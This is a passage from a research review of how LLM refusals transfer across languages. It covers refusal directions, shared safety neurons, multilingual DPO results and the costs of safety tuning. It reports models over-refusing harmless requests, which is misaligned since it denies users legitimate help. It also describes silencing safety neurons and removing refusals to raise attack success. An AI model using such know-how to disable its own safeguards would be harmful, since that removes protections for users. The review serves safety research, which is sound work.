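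These results don't show that Bashkir has its own refusal mechanism. If it did, removing the Bashkir direction should have made the model answer more harmful Bashkir requests, but it answered fewer. A simpler explanation is that the model refuses so rarely in Bashkir that comparing harmful and harmless Bashkir requests captures little about refusal. When Ivanova added the English direction, harmful answers fell from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik.

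Ivanova measured every direction at layer 30, but the Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at layers 35 to 40, so a Bashkir direction from a later layer might have transferred better. She also tested only one model and had to check the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian.

### The missing signal in four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, by Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, provides the strongest evidence against a refusal signal common to all languages. They measured how far harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili moved along the English refusal direction. The results below are for literal translations at layer 16, as a share of the English signal.

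| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |

Only Swahili in Llama kept more than 10%. A negative figure means that harmful requests moved slightly away from the English direction.

Local expressions were not the main cause of the weak signal, because it was about as weak for literal translations as for versions that native speakers had rewritten with such expressions. Within each language, the two versions also produced very similar differences, with cosines of 0.95 to 0.996. The models therefore seem to have processed them as similar requests, but this does not show that the models matched either version to its English equivalent.

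The models split Amharic words into many fragments and often produced corrupted text, so poor language ability may explain some of the weak signals in Amharic. But it cannot explain why Mistral answered one harmful Swahili request, because the answer was in coherent, grammatical Swahili.

Oppong and colleagues observed activations without changing them and describe their evidence as correlational. Experiments that change activations suggest that a weak natural refusal signal does not rule out a shared mechanism. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) used activations from English alone to restore refusals in Hausa, Igbo, Igala and Yoruba, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The method failed in some settings and backfired in others, but the results suggest that these models can refuse a Hausa request through a signal learned in English, even if the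 request itself seldom produces that signal.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A model might fail to refuse a harmful request because it does not recognise the harm, or because it recognises the harm but does not act on it. Aziz, Hanif and Koto tried to distinguish these two causes in three models and 23 languages in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026). The models refused 88% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 44% in six low-resource ones: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

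The researchers measured one direction from ten high-resource languages and scored every request by its position along it. They calculated how often a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one in the same language. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5, and the rate was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the models seldom refused. But harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores overall, so fewer reached the range in which the models usually refuse. Adding more of the direction restored many, but not all, of the missing refusals.

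This seems to conflict with the results of Oppong and colleagues, since both studies include Swahili and Amharic. A small movement along a direction can still separate two groups if the scores within each group vary little, but that cannot explain the negative figures for Amharic in Llama and Qwen. The researchers also used different requests and measured Llama at different layers, and Aziz and colleagues combined ten languages instead of using English alone. Nobody has shown which of these differences matters.

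A third study, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), also separates recognizing harm from refusing. It covers English and several Indian languages in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. It reports that the middle layers represented harm similarly across languages, though more strongly in English. The change that produced the refusal came later and was almost at right angles to the harm signal. A model can therefore recognize harm in many languages while refusing in only some of them.

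### Shared neurons and pathways

Other researchers have looked for the individual neurons that support refusal. They silence a set of neurons and count how many more harmful answers the model gives. If refusal relies on the same neurons in every language, silencing them should make the model less safe in all languages.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, searched the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of a text. For each language, they kept the neurons that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for answering ordinary ones. The neurons that a language shared with English made up less than 0.3% of the total. Miao and colleagues identified pathways, or links between safety neurons in neighbouring layers. Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, searched the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.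 They kept only the neurons that ranked among the top 5,000 in each of six languages, from English to Bengali, which were 0.12% to 0.15% of the neurons they examined.

The table shows how many percentage points each intervention added to the attack success rate on MultiJail.

| Study and model | Random parts silenced | Shared safety parts silenced | All safety parts silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3 (8B) | +1.0 | +11.9 | +32.6 |
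| Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 (8B) | +1.4 | +5.7 | +36.0 |
| Miao and colleagues, Qwen3 (8B) | +0.2 | +35.2 | +33.5 |
| Miao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 (8B) | −2.8 | +9.8 | +17.2 |
| Xie and colleagues, Qwen3 (8B) | +1.2 | +52.7 | +60.4 |
| Xie and colleagues, Llama 3.1 (8B) | −2.3 | +45.1 | +49.9 |

Silencing the shared parts made the models less safe every time, while silencing the same number of random parts made little difference. The first two studies averaged these results over languages other than English, so the shared parts evidently help cause refusals in lower-resource languages. A stricter control would silence neurons that are equally active but respond to something other than harm.

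The studies disagree about how much of a model's safety depends on the shared parts. Zhang and colleagues describe silencing the shared neurons as comparable in effect to silencing all safety neurons. But in their data, the effect was only about a sixth as large in Llama and a third as large in Qwen, although the figures for all safety neurons also include English. In the *Safety Kernel* experiments, the shared neurons accounted for about 90% of the full effect. The two teams searched different kinds of layers, which may explain part of the gap. The exact sizes are also uncertain, since silencing only the shared pathways in Qwen did slightly more damage than silencing all of them.

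Xie and colleagues also tried the reverse: they recorded the shared neurons' average activity during English and Chinese refusals, then added it while three models answered requests in other languages. Average attack success rates fell in all three models.

Similar languages may share more safety neurons. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports that, in models that accept images as well as text, safety neurons found in German worked better for French and Spanish than those found in Chinese.

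### When safety and language overlap

A shared mechanism can still be hard to change without side effects. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar examined whether the parts of a model that affect safety also affect which language it writes in. They used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. For each of eight languages, they picked the five features that best predicted a harmful answer and the five that best identified the language, then measured how closely the two sets pointed in the same direction.

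In the late layers, where the safety signals were strongest, the average cosine similarity between the two sets was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 (8B) and 0.34 in Qwen2.5 (7B). In Gemma 2 (9B), it was only about 0.1.

The overlap predicted what happened when the researchers changed the features. Suppressing those linked to harmful Hindi answers made all three models safer, but Llama and Qwen then wrote much less in Hindi, while Gemma's answers stayed in Hindi. The researchers also replaced Vietnamese safety features with Chinese ones. The two sets were very similar in Qwen (cosine 0.81) and unrelated in Llama (0.03). The share of lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points in Qwen and by less than one point in Llama. Using only safety features that did not overlap with language kept the answers in Vietnamese, but harmful answers fell by 12% instead of 20%.

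English shared the fewest safety features with other languages in the late layers of all three models. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that the English direction worked in almost every language in the same models. In Llama, they found the closest match between languages around layer 12 of 32, and Upadhyaya and Sikdar also found the most shared safety features in the middle layers. The model's representations of English may be closer to those of other languages when it interprets a request than when it writes the answer.

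The overlap results cover only five features of each kind. The researchers do not know why Gemma differs, but its original training data, safety tuning or design could be responsible.

### Predictions about new safety data

Most of these experiments measure models that had already been safety-tuned. They can show which mechanisms a model has, but new training may strengthen those mechanisms, damage them or build others.

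If languages share one refusal mechanism, Italian safety data would help only in languages where harmful requests trigger that mechanism. Any damage from the data would spread to those languages too.

Two of the neuron studies include training experiments that partly test this. Zhang and colleagues trained only the English safety neurons, first on English data and then on the same data with translations added. These are the average attack success rates on MultiJail.

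| Model | Before | English data | English data and translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 10.9% | 23.5% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 19.9% | 21.7% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 31.5% | 11.0% | 2.2% |

English data helped Llama a great deal but more than doubled Gemma's rate, so English examples do not always help, even when languages share neurons. The translated set presumably contained several times as many examples, which may explain part of its advantage. Miao and colleagues trained Gemma's safety pathways on several languages, leaving out one at a time. The rate fell in each of five held-out languages, including Bengali and Nepali, and the average dropped from 10.1% to 3.9%. In both studies, lower-resource languages used more of the shared neurons or pathways after multilingual training.

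If the weak point is the link between a harmful request and the refusal, a few examples in a language like Bashkir could help there far more than additional English ones, which will do little. As in LASA, Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on activations from other languages, but they also adjusted its threshold for each low-resource language. Doing this with one or two harmful examples and as many harmless ones often made the classifier more accurate. Adjusting a threshold is easier than teaching a model to refuse, so ordinary safety tuning would probably need more examples.

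Those local examples might not have to be in the language the team wants to protect. In Gemma, a classifier given examples from one low-resource language scored an average of 0.908 out of 1 on the others, almost the same as its 0.912 on that language. In Llama, the average was 0.628 on the other languages and 0.804 on the same one. Amharic or Yoruba examples could therefore help with Swahili in some models, but the team would have to test its own model.

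The overlap between safety and language suggests that, after training on Italian refusals, Llama and Qwen would be more likely than Gemma to answer Swahili requests in the wrong language. Upadhyaya and Sikdar changed activations but did not train the models, so this prediction still needs to be tested with real safety data.

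## Does model size decide between help and harm?

A team whose Italian examples weaken refusals in other languages might hope that a larger model would fix this. The translation experiments suggest that interference should be slight or absent in models with billions of parameters, the size safety teams usually tune.

Krasnodębska and colleagues provide the most direct test because they tuned models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on the same mixes of languages. Their dataset, RefusEU, covers six languages they call high-resource (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and six they call low-resource (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian). Language models wrote the harmful requests in each language, and the researchers kept 2,889 training pairs and 1,400 test requests per language. The training pairs cover 14 kinds of harm unevenly, with 350 on violent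 crime and 35 on self-harm, but the proportions are the same in every language.

Both Llama models started without refusal behavior because another developer had removed it. On average, the smaller one gave harmful answers to 59% of the test requests and the larger one to 68%.

### Four mixes at two sizes

The researchers tuned each model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) on four sets of preference pairs. These are the average attack success rates (ASRs) afterwards.

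| Safety data | Pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 8B, all twelve | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource | 70B, all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76% | 3.29% | 2.52% | 1.17% | 9.06% | 5.12% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.56% | 3.85% | 3.20% | 0.59% | 5.18% | 2.89% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36% | 2.89% | 2.13% | 1.17% | 2.86% | 2.01% |
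| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.06% | 5.98% | 3.52% | 0.17% | 0.77% | 0.47% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues write that the twelve-language mix gave the lowest rates at both sizes, but their results show this only for the 70B model. In the 8B model, that mix had the highest average rate of the four mixes and did best only in the high-resource languages.

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because adding the English pairs to the other eleven languages increases the data by only 9%. In the 70B model, the addition cut the average ASR by 77%, and the rate fell in every language except Slovak. In the 8B model, it raised the average by 65%. That model became safer in English, German, French and Spanish, but less safe in all six low-resource languages. In Slovak, the rate rose from 3.6% to 9.2%.

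Taken by itself, this result fits the translation experiments, with interference in the small model and positive transfer in the large one. But English data alone worked very well in the 8B model, so it is odd that the same pairs did harm when added to data in eleven other languages.

Each figure also comes from a single training run, and the 70B results for Polish suggest that runs can differ a great deal. The rate in Polish was 0.1% after training on the six high-resource languages, which do not include Polish, but 8.3% after training on the eleven languages other than English, which do. That gap is too large to be explained by chance in a test of 1,400 requests, and a lack of Polish data cannot explain it either.

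Two other test sets, both designed to provoke toxic text, give mixed support for interference in the 8B model. On RTP-LX, the twelve-language mix was again the worst, at 2.2%, compared with 1.0% for English only. On PolygloToxicityPrompts, which covers eight of the languages, all four mixes fell between 2.5% and 3.3%, and the mix without English was the worst.

### One language at a time

The researchers also tuned the 8B model on each language separately, using 2,889 pairs each time. This table shows the ASR in six of the test languages and the average over all twelve, listing the most helpful training languages first.

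| Training language | English | Spanish | Portuguese | Polish | Czech | Latvian | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 73.5% | 70.2% | 79.0% | 58.8% | 53.9% | 59.4% |
| English | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 6.2% | 2.5% |
| French | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 2.3% | 1.9% | 7.3% | 3.5% |
| German | 3.9% | 3.4% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.6% | 16.3% | 5.8% |
| Polish | 12.0% | 4.7% | 5.3% | 3.4% | 5.6% | 19.6% | 8.1% |
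| Spanish | 6.6% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 23.8% | 8.3% |
| Czech | 10.5% | 5.1% | 5.4% | 3.9% | 1.2% | 18.8% | 8.3% |
| Slovenian | 18.2% | 8.5% | 7.9% | 10.9% | 7.5% | 18.9% | 10.8% |
| Italian | 3.7% | 12.4% | 6.2% | 9.0% | 7.6% | 25.8% | 10.8% |
| Slovak | 17.6% | 10.1% | 9.4% | 12.8% | 4.6% | 17.5% | 11.2% |
| Portuguese | 5.3% | 2.1% | 4.9% | 6.4% | 7.8% | 26.1% | 11.5% |
| Lithuanian | 26.6% | 18.6% | 14.9% | 20.3% | 15.1% | 13.8% | 15.1% |
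| Latvian | 35.0% | 26.1% | 22.1% | 33.0% | 23.9% | 8.1% | 20.8% |

Tuning made the model safer in all 144 combinations of training and test language, so there was no interference compared with adding no data. The smallest improvement was in German after training on Slovenian, where the rate fell by 35%.

In the 8B model, training on English data worked slightly better than training on the test language's own data. Across the other eleven languages, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 2.7% after English training and 3.4% after training in the test language. English training gave a lower ASR in seven of them, including Latvian, while German, French, Czech and Slovenian did better with their own data. These results give little support to the view that safety training works best in the language being tested, at least for European languages. Transfer from other languages to English was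 much weaker, and training on Latvian pairs left the English ASR at 35%.

The amount of Latvian text in the model's original training is a likelier reason for the weak results from Latvian than the quality of its pairs, though the amount of text does not explain why Polish and Czech data worked better than Italian or Portuguese. When a reviewer checked 100 pairs in each language, all the chosen answers were safe refusals, but only 63 of the rejected Latvian answers were dangerous, compared with 93 in English. A harmless rejected answer gives DPO less to contrast with the refusal. However, French also had 63 dangerous rejected answers and German had only 57, and data in both languages helped other languages far more than Latvian data did.

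### Resource level and related languages

In translation, languages with little data gained the most from sharing a model, while English gained little or lost. After safety training in one of the other eleven languages, however, the ASR fell by an average of 83% in English but by only 67% in Latvian and Lithuanian, the smallest falls. The comparison is imperfect because the prediction from translation assumes that English already has plenty of its own data, whereas here the model had lost its refusals in English too.

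Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that safety transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. Their evidence is that the two languages have similar rates after the same training. But this shows only that the two respond alike to training, not that Polish data is especially good for Czech. Polish pairs left the Czech rate at 5.6%, while French, English and German pairs all left it below 3%.

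Training in a related language gave at most a small benefit when averaged over whole language families. The four Slavic languages averaged 8.0% after training in another Slavic language, 8.9% after training in a Romance language, and 3.1% after training in English or German. The specific training language therefore mattered more than whether it was related.

Some pairs of closely related languages did better than the averages suggest. Portuguese data gave its lowest rate in Spanish, lower even than in Portuguese, and Slovak data gave its lowest rate in Czech. The two Baltic languages, Lithuanian and Latvian, gave conflicting results. Lithuanian data was the third-best choice for Latvian among the other languages, but Latvian data was the second-worst choice for Lithuanian. The matrix cannot show whether a shared script helps, because all twelve languages use the Latin alphabet.

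### Did the 8B model run out of room?

Capacity dilution would explain why the twelve-language mix did worse than English alone in the 8B model and much better in the 70B one.

The other two mixes do not fit the capacity explanation. If the 8B model lacked capacity, its average ASR should rise steadily as languages are added, but it was 2.5% with one language, 3.2% with six, 2.1% with eleven and 3.5% with twelve. Limited capacity does not explain why ASR was lowest with eleven languages and highest with twelve.

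Even when trained on all twelve languages, the 8B model had about 230,000 parameters per training pair, far more than the roughly 12 per pair at which interference disappeared in the Spanish translation experiments.

Refusal seems to need very little room in any case. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, taught three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. They used LoRA adapters, which add a product of two much smaller matrices to each weight matrix *W*:

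new weights = *W* + (α ÷ *r*) × *B* × *A*

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* is *d* by *r* and *A* is *r* by *k*. The constant α sets the strength of the change, and the rank *r* limits how complex it can be. At rank 1, the adapter has *d* + *k* numbers. For a matrix of 4,000 by 14,000, that is 18,000 trainable numbers alongside 56 million fixed ones.

Rank-1 changes were enough to make the models about as safe as copies in which training had changed every weight. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried other ranks on the 14-billion-parameter model, none gave a clearly better balance of safety and reasoning. The refusals they used were only in English, so other languages might need their own changes. But even a separate rank-1 change for each of twelve languages would take only 216,000 numbers in the example, or 0.4% of the size of the matrix.

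Other models of the same size have become much safer on average after training on more languages. Neuwinger and colleagues tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 44 languages at once, and their average ASR on translated HarmBench requests fell from 21.5% to 2.9% in Olmo 3 and from 10.3% to 1.4% in Apertus. A smaller mix of languages might have lowered ASR further.

Interference is still possible in the 8B model. Changes that improve refusals in English could undo some of the changes that improve them in Slovak, however much unused capacity the model has.

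### More data and more training

The most surprising result for the size prediction is that English-only training worked much worse in the larger model. It left the low-resource languages at 9.1% in the 70B model, compared with 3.3% in the 8B model. The gap was widest in Slovenian (19.8% against 2.1%) and Slovak (13.5% against 3.6%). If larger models transferred safety better, the 70B model should have the lower figures.

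The amount of training is one possible reason. In the 70B model, the average ASR fell with every increase in training pairs, from 5.1% with 2,889 pairs to 0.5% with 34,668, although each increase also added languages. The 8B model showed no such trend.

The larger model probably also got fewer updates from the same data. The researchers trained both models for three passes through the data, at the same learning rate, but used 12 chips for the 8B model and 24 for the 70B model. Each chip contributed two examples to every update. If all the chips worked on different examples, English-only training gave the small model about 360 updates and the large one about 180. With all twelve languages, the large model would have had about 2,170.

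The 8B model may therefore have learned most of what it could from the English pairs, while the 70B model's training may have ended too early. To check, the researchers could train the 70B model on English for longer, or on 34,668 English pairs instead of 2,889. If its Slovenian rate then fell close to the 1.5% it reached with all twelve languages, the extra languages would not have been necessary.

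The training pairs in low-resource languages probably did contribute something. Expanding the 70B model's training from English to all six high-resource languages gave it six times as much data and cut the rate in low-resource languages from 9.1% to 5.2%. Expanding to all twelve languages only doubled the data, but cut the rate to 0.8%. Because this second step added the pairs in low-resource languages, the 70B results are stronger evidence than the 8B results that training data in a language improves safety in that language.

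The models are also harder to compare because, after tuning, the 8B model often answered in a different language from the request, while the 70B model seldom did. Some of the 8B model's success in languages like Slovenian may come from switching to a language in which it refused more readily.

### Two different starting models

Krasnodębska and colleagues describe both starting models as versions of Llama 3.1 Instruct, but for the 8B model they link to *NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated*. Its developer, mlabonne, describes it there as a version of Daredevil-8B that was tuned with DPO after its refusals were removed, to restore abilities that the removal had damaged. Daredevil-8B combines the weights of nine versions of Llama 3, the generation before Llama 3.1 (mlabonne, *Daredevil-8B*, 2024).

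The Llama generation matters for a study of languages because Meta lists different supported languages for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Meta intended Llama 3 for use in English and listed other languages as out of scope, although *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) notes that the model's original training included multilingual text. For Llama 3.1 70B, Meta lists eight supported languages, including all six that RefusEU treats as high-resource and none of the six it treats as low-resource.

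If the link is right, the two models differ in generation, intended languages and amount of prior tuning, as well as size. One might expect an older model built for English to carry English refusals over to Slovenian less well, which makes the 8B result even more surprising. But that model's earlier round of DPO could have made it respond faster to more DPO. The experiment cannot show which of these differences mattered.

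Both models had their refusals removed before the safety training. This probably left intact most of what the models had learned about harmful requests in each language, so training on a few thousand English pairs might only have had to reconnect that knowledge to refusing. Teaching a model to refuse for the first time, or to recognise a new kind of harm, could transfer less well to other languages. Neuwinger and colleagues tuned a version of Apertus that had gone through only its original training, but they used all 44 languages together, so their result does not show how well training in one language would have transferred to the others.

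### Other comparisons between sizes

As released by their developers, larger models are often safer in low-resource languages. On the RefusEU test, where lower scores are safer, the ordinary Llama 3.1 models averaged 18.5% in these languages at 8 billion parameters and 4.4% at 70 billion. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 averaged about 17% at 7 billion and 4% at 14 billion. In English, though, the larger Llama did worse than the smaller one, scoring 3.3% compared with 0.6%.

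Apertus shows the opposite pattern. Neuwinger and colleagues found that the 70B version gave more harmful answers to translated requests than the 8B version on both test sets (14.2% against 10.5% on the WildGuardMix set). The 70B version also refused about half to two thirds as many harmless requests, so it may just refuse less often overall. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024), an earlier comparison of many models, found no clear trend between size and multilingual safety and suggested that the quality of the safety tuning may explain the differences.

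Comparisons of released models cannot show what new safety data does, and few tuning experiments vary model size. Hawkins and colleagues varied it, but trained on harmless data rather than safety data. From each of three families, they tested one model of about 1 billion parameters or less and one of 3 or 4 billion. Safety generally changed less in the larger models, but not in a consistent direction. Extra size did not prevent losses in Llama or Gemma. The 3-billion-parameter Llama complied with harmful English requests more often after training in any of the nine languages, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma lost safety mainly in the language it had just been trained on.

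*MPO* (2025) introduced one of the multilingual preference methods that Yang and colleagues later tested, but it leaves open whether the method's advantage lasts in larger models. Yang and colleagues tested LASA, their own classifier-based method, on Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The average attack success rate over ten languages stayed at about 3% to 4% across those sizes.

Research on general knowledge and reasoning suggests why size might help up to a point. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) found that larger models carry knowledge from one language to another better, but that the gains shrink with each increase in size. *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) found slow progress with size within the Gemma 3 family, and transfer that already works in small models. Four models with roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters kept 50% to 80% of their accuracy when the questions were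 in another language.

Yang and colleagues found a similarly shaped curve for recognising harm in Swahili. If larger models are safer in Swahili because they know more of it, spare capacity isn't needed to explain the pattern. A team worried about safety in Swahili would then learn more from testing how well each model understands the language than from its number of parameters.

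## What safety tuning costs in ability, helpfulness and reply language

A model can give fewer harmful answers in Swahili and still serve Swahili speakers worse, because it knows less, refuses harmless questions or replies in a language they can't read. Whether a lower attack success rate (ASR) means a better model depends on what counts as harm. If only dangerous answers count, the transfer view is well supported, since English tuning alone often removes most of them in other languages. If lost knowledge and helpfulness also count, there is more evidence for the interference view. If users must also be able to read the refusals they get, there is a stronger case for safety data in each language.

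### Knowledge and writing

Tuning a model on refusals doesn't necessarily reduce its knowledge much. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested their models on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, in nine of their twelve tuning languages plus Chinese and Korean. After tuning on all twelve languages, the average score fell from 52.35 to 52.04 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 72.97 to 72.73 in the 70-billion-parameter one. The score fell by no more than 0.74 points in any language.

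Neuwinger and colleagues found larger losses after their two rounds of tuning. Llama 3.1 (8B) fell from 72.0 to 63.6 on the English MMLU exam and from 84.0 to 68.5 on school arithmetic. Apertus (8B) kept its MMLU score but lost 12 points in arithmetic. Arithmetic performance also declined in the distillation experiments of Zhang, Liu and colleagues.

General instructions, rather than refusals, may have hurt arithmetic. They made up almost three quarters of the first round of training, and the researchers suspect their quality was the problem. One comparison supports this. Apertus 1.5 scored 67.6 in arithmetic before tuning, 66.8 after training on the safety data alone, and 58.0 when the mix included the general instructions. The older Apertus, though, did equally badly with or without them.

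To test whether their models could still write, which multiple-choice exams don't show, Krasnodębska and colleagues gave them 50 everyday tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request. Another model rated the answers from 1 to 5. After safety tuning in twelve languages, the 70B model's average correctness score fell from 4.53 to 4.32 in the high-resource languages and from 4.15 to 3.31 in the low-resource ones. Its score in Latvian fell from 4.04 to 2.58. Fluency, however, mostly improved.

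In the 8B model, the researchers report larger losses of both fluency and correctness in low-resource languages. The size of those losses is doubtful. The published correctness scores for the model before tuning match its fluency scores to two decimal places in all six low-resource languages, which suggests a copying error. Also, the fluency scores in those languages fell only when the safety data left out English.

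Every preferred answer in this training set was a refusal, so some of the lost correctness could come from models refusing ordinary tasks, but the study did not test for over-refusal. Neuwinger and colleagues later tested a public Llama model tuned on the same dataset and measured an average ASR of 0.0% on the non-English part of MultiJail. That score could come from an excellent model or from one that refuses nearly everything.

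### The language of the reply

Krasnodębska and colleagues also measured language consistency, the share of answers in the language of the request. Unlike the 70B model, the 8B model often switched languages, as these results for four languages show.

| Safety data (8B model) | German | Czech | Slovak | Slovenian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 82.1% | 73.8% | 87.1% |
| English only | 44.6% | 40.8% | 23.4% | 43.7% |
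| The test language only | 17.0% | 46.1% | 48.1% | 74.6% |
| Italian only | 67.9% | 91.9% | 78.6% | 76.4% |
| All twelve languages | 56.9% | 82.4% | 62.5% | 42.3% |

English-only tuning cut consistency by 41 to 50 percentage points in these languages, slightly more than the "nearly 40%" in the paper's text. It also cut the ASR in Slovak from 62% to under 4%. This fits the prediction from machine translation that the decision to refuse carries over more easily than the ability to phrase the refusal in the user's language.

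The rest of the table fits that prediction less well. German examples left just 17% of the model's answers in German, though they should have fixed its German if it only lacked practice in phrasing refusals. Italian examples did far less damage. The preference pairs may explain part of this, because both answers in each pair were in the language of the request, so the data never marked a reply in the wrong language as worse. A team could add pairs in which the chosen answer is a Slovak refusal and the rejected one is an English refusal.

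An English refusal to a Slovak user counts as safe under ASR. That is reasonable for a request about making a weapon, because the user gets no dangerous information. It is less reasonable for someone who writes about suicide and needs to understand the reply. The refusals in this dataset also explain why a request is dangerous, which doesn't help a user who can't read English. After English-only tuning, at most 23.4% of the harmful Slovak requests could have received a refusal in Slovak.

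Krasnodębska and colleagues report that forcing a small model to answer in the user's language can make it less safe. If the 8B model refuses partly because it has switched to English, a user who insists on a reply in Slovak might get the harmful answer.

Switching also occurs outside small experimental models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had an ASR of at most 2% in every language of this test, but it nearly always refused with the same English sentence. Only 1% of its answers to German requests were in German. Developers should therefore publish both the share of harmful answers and the share of refusals that users can read for each language.

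### Refusing harmless requests

To measure over-refusal fairly, researchers need harmless requests that look dangerous, which they can get from matched prompts. An invented example is the template "How do I get [item] through airport security?", filled once with "a knife" and once with "baby formula". The two requests share their wording, language and any translation errors, so a model that refuses both is reacting to how the question is phrased rather than to what the user wants.

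Neuwinger and colleagues tested models on such pairs before and after multilingual tuning. The table shows how often three models refused the harmless versions of the HarmBench requests.

| Model | Test language | Before | After fine-tuning | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (8B) | English | 20.8% | 10.2% | 6.2% |
| Apertus (8B) | Multilingual average | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
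| Llama 3.1 (8B) | English | 6.4% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Multilingual average | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |
| Olmo 3 (7B) | English | 10.3% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Olmo 3 (7B) | Multilingual average | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |

Olmo's refusals of harmless requests rose tenfold on average across languages but did not change in English, so a developer who tested only in English would have missed the increase. Preference tuning then reduced these refusals in all three models, probably because nine in ten of its training pairs concerned harmless requests.

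When the researchers counted only complete refusals, most of the over-refusal that fine-tuning had added disappeared, because the models had mainly given hedged or partial answers.

Miao and colleagues, who trained only the safety pathways they had found, tested their models on XSTest, whose 250 harmless English questions include "How do I kill a Python process?" Refusals fell slightly in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 but rose in Qwen3 (8B) from 1.6% to 5.6%, or from 4 questions to 14. They call this comparable to the original model, but the rise is larger than chance would usually produce. Their multilingual check used ordinary exam questions, which were unlikely to prompt refusals from any model.

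How often a model refuses also depends on the language it must answer in. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports on models that had to translate and summarise legitimate court documents. For the same content, the odds that Llama refused were more than seven times as high when it had to write in French as in German. GPT-OSS refused most often when writing in Italian. A test that varies only the language of the request would not detect these differences.

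### Less helpful answers

A model can also answer a harmless question but leave out useful detail. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured this by comparing four large models with copies whose refusals other developers had removed. They put 300 harmless but dangerous-looking questions to each pair in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and a judge model chose the more helpful answer. They define the cost of safety in a language as:

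safety cost = share of comparisons won by the copy without refusals

Outside English, this loss was on average 19.3 percentage points higher than in English for Gemma 3 (27B) and 10.9 points higher for Qwen2.5 (72B). For Llama 3.3 (70B), the difference was 0.6 points, and for Qwen3 (32B) the loss was 10.3 points lower. The paper concludes that non-English users consistently lose more, but this is true of only two of the four models. It attributes the small loss in Qwen3 to safety training that has little effect outside English.

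Refusals explain most of the drop in helpfulness on the hardest questions but little of it on the others, where the safety-tuned models gave fewer practical steps and examples. Answer length explains some of the drop, which shrank to 13.3 points in Gemma and 8.0 in Qwen2.5 among answers of similar length.

When a second judge checked part of the data for three of the models, the safety-tuned versions won more often than they lost in all four languages tested. They won 69% of comparisons in English and 58% in Korean, so Korean users still benefited from the tuning, but less than English users did.

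In one experiment, Yoon and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3 (8B) on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions, then gave one copy 20,000 English safety examples and the other 20,000 more multilingual instructions. The copy without safety data won 57.9% of the comparisons in English, but only 40% to 44% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. The English safety examples apparently made the model less helpful in English but not in the other four languages. Because the two sets of 20,000 examples also differed in language and source, the safety content may not be the only cause.

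### Judges and translations

All of these measurements rely on an automatic judge, and judges agree more on refusals than on harm. In the relabelling check by Neuwinger and colleagues, Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.90 for refusals of harmless requests but only 0.40 to 0.46 for harmful answers. Their main judge was stricter and counted partly harmful answers as harmful when the others did not.

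Changing the judge can change whether a model appears safer in English or in translation. On HarmBench, the original Apertus was 4.1 points less safe in translation than in English according to the main judge, but 1.6 points safer according to Llama Guard 4. Rates from different studies are even harder to compare. For the original Llama 3.1 (8B) on the English requests in MultiJail, Neuwinger and colleagues report an ASR of 1.6%, Yang and colleagues 13%, and Miao and colleagues 14.6%.

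Translation errors can make a model look safer than it is, when a harmful request loses its meaning, or too strict, when a harmless request comes out sounding sinister. *Command A* (2025), the report on a model from the company Cohere, describes how annotators corrected the machine-translated prompts and made them sound natural. Yoon and colleagues also checked the answers by translating them back into English and having them judged again, which changed the average result by less than one point. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) recommends reporting refusals separately from harmful answers, because a garbled reply belongs in neither category.

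### Differences too small to trust

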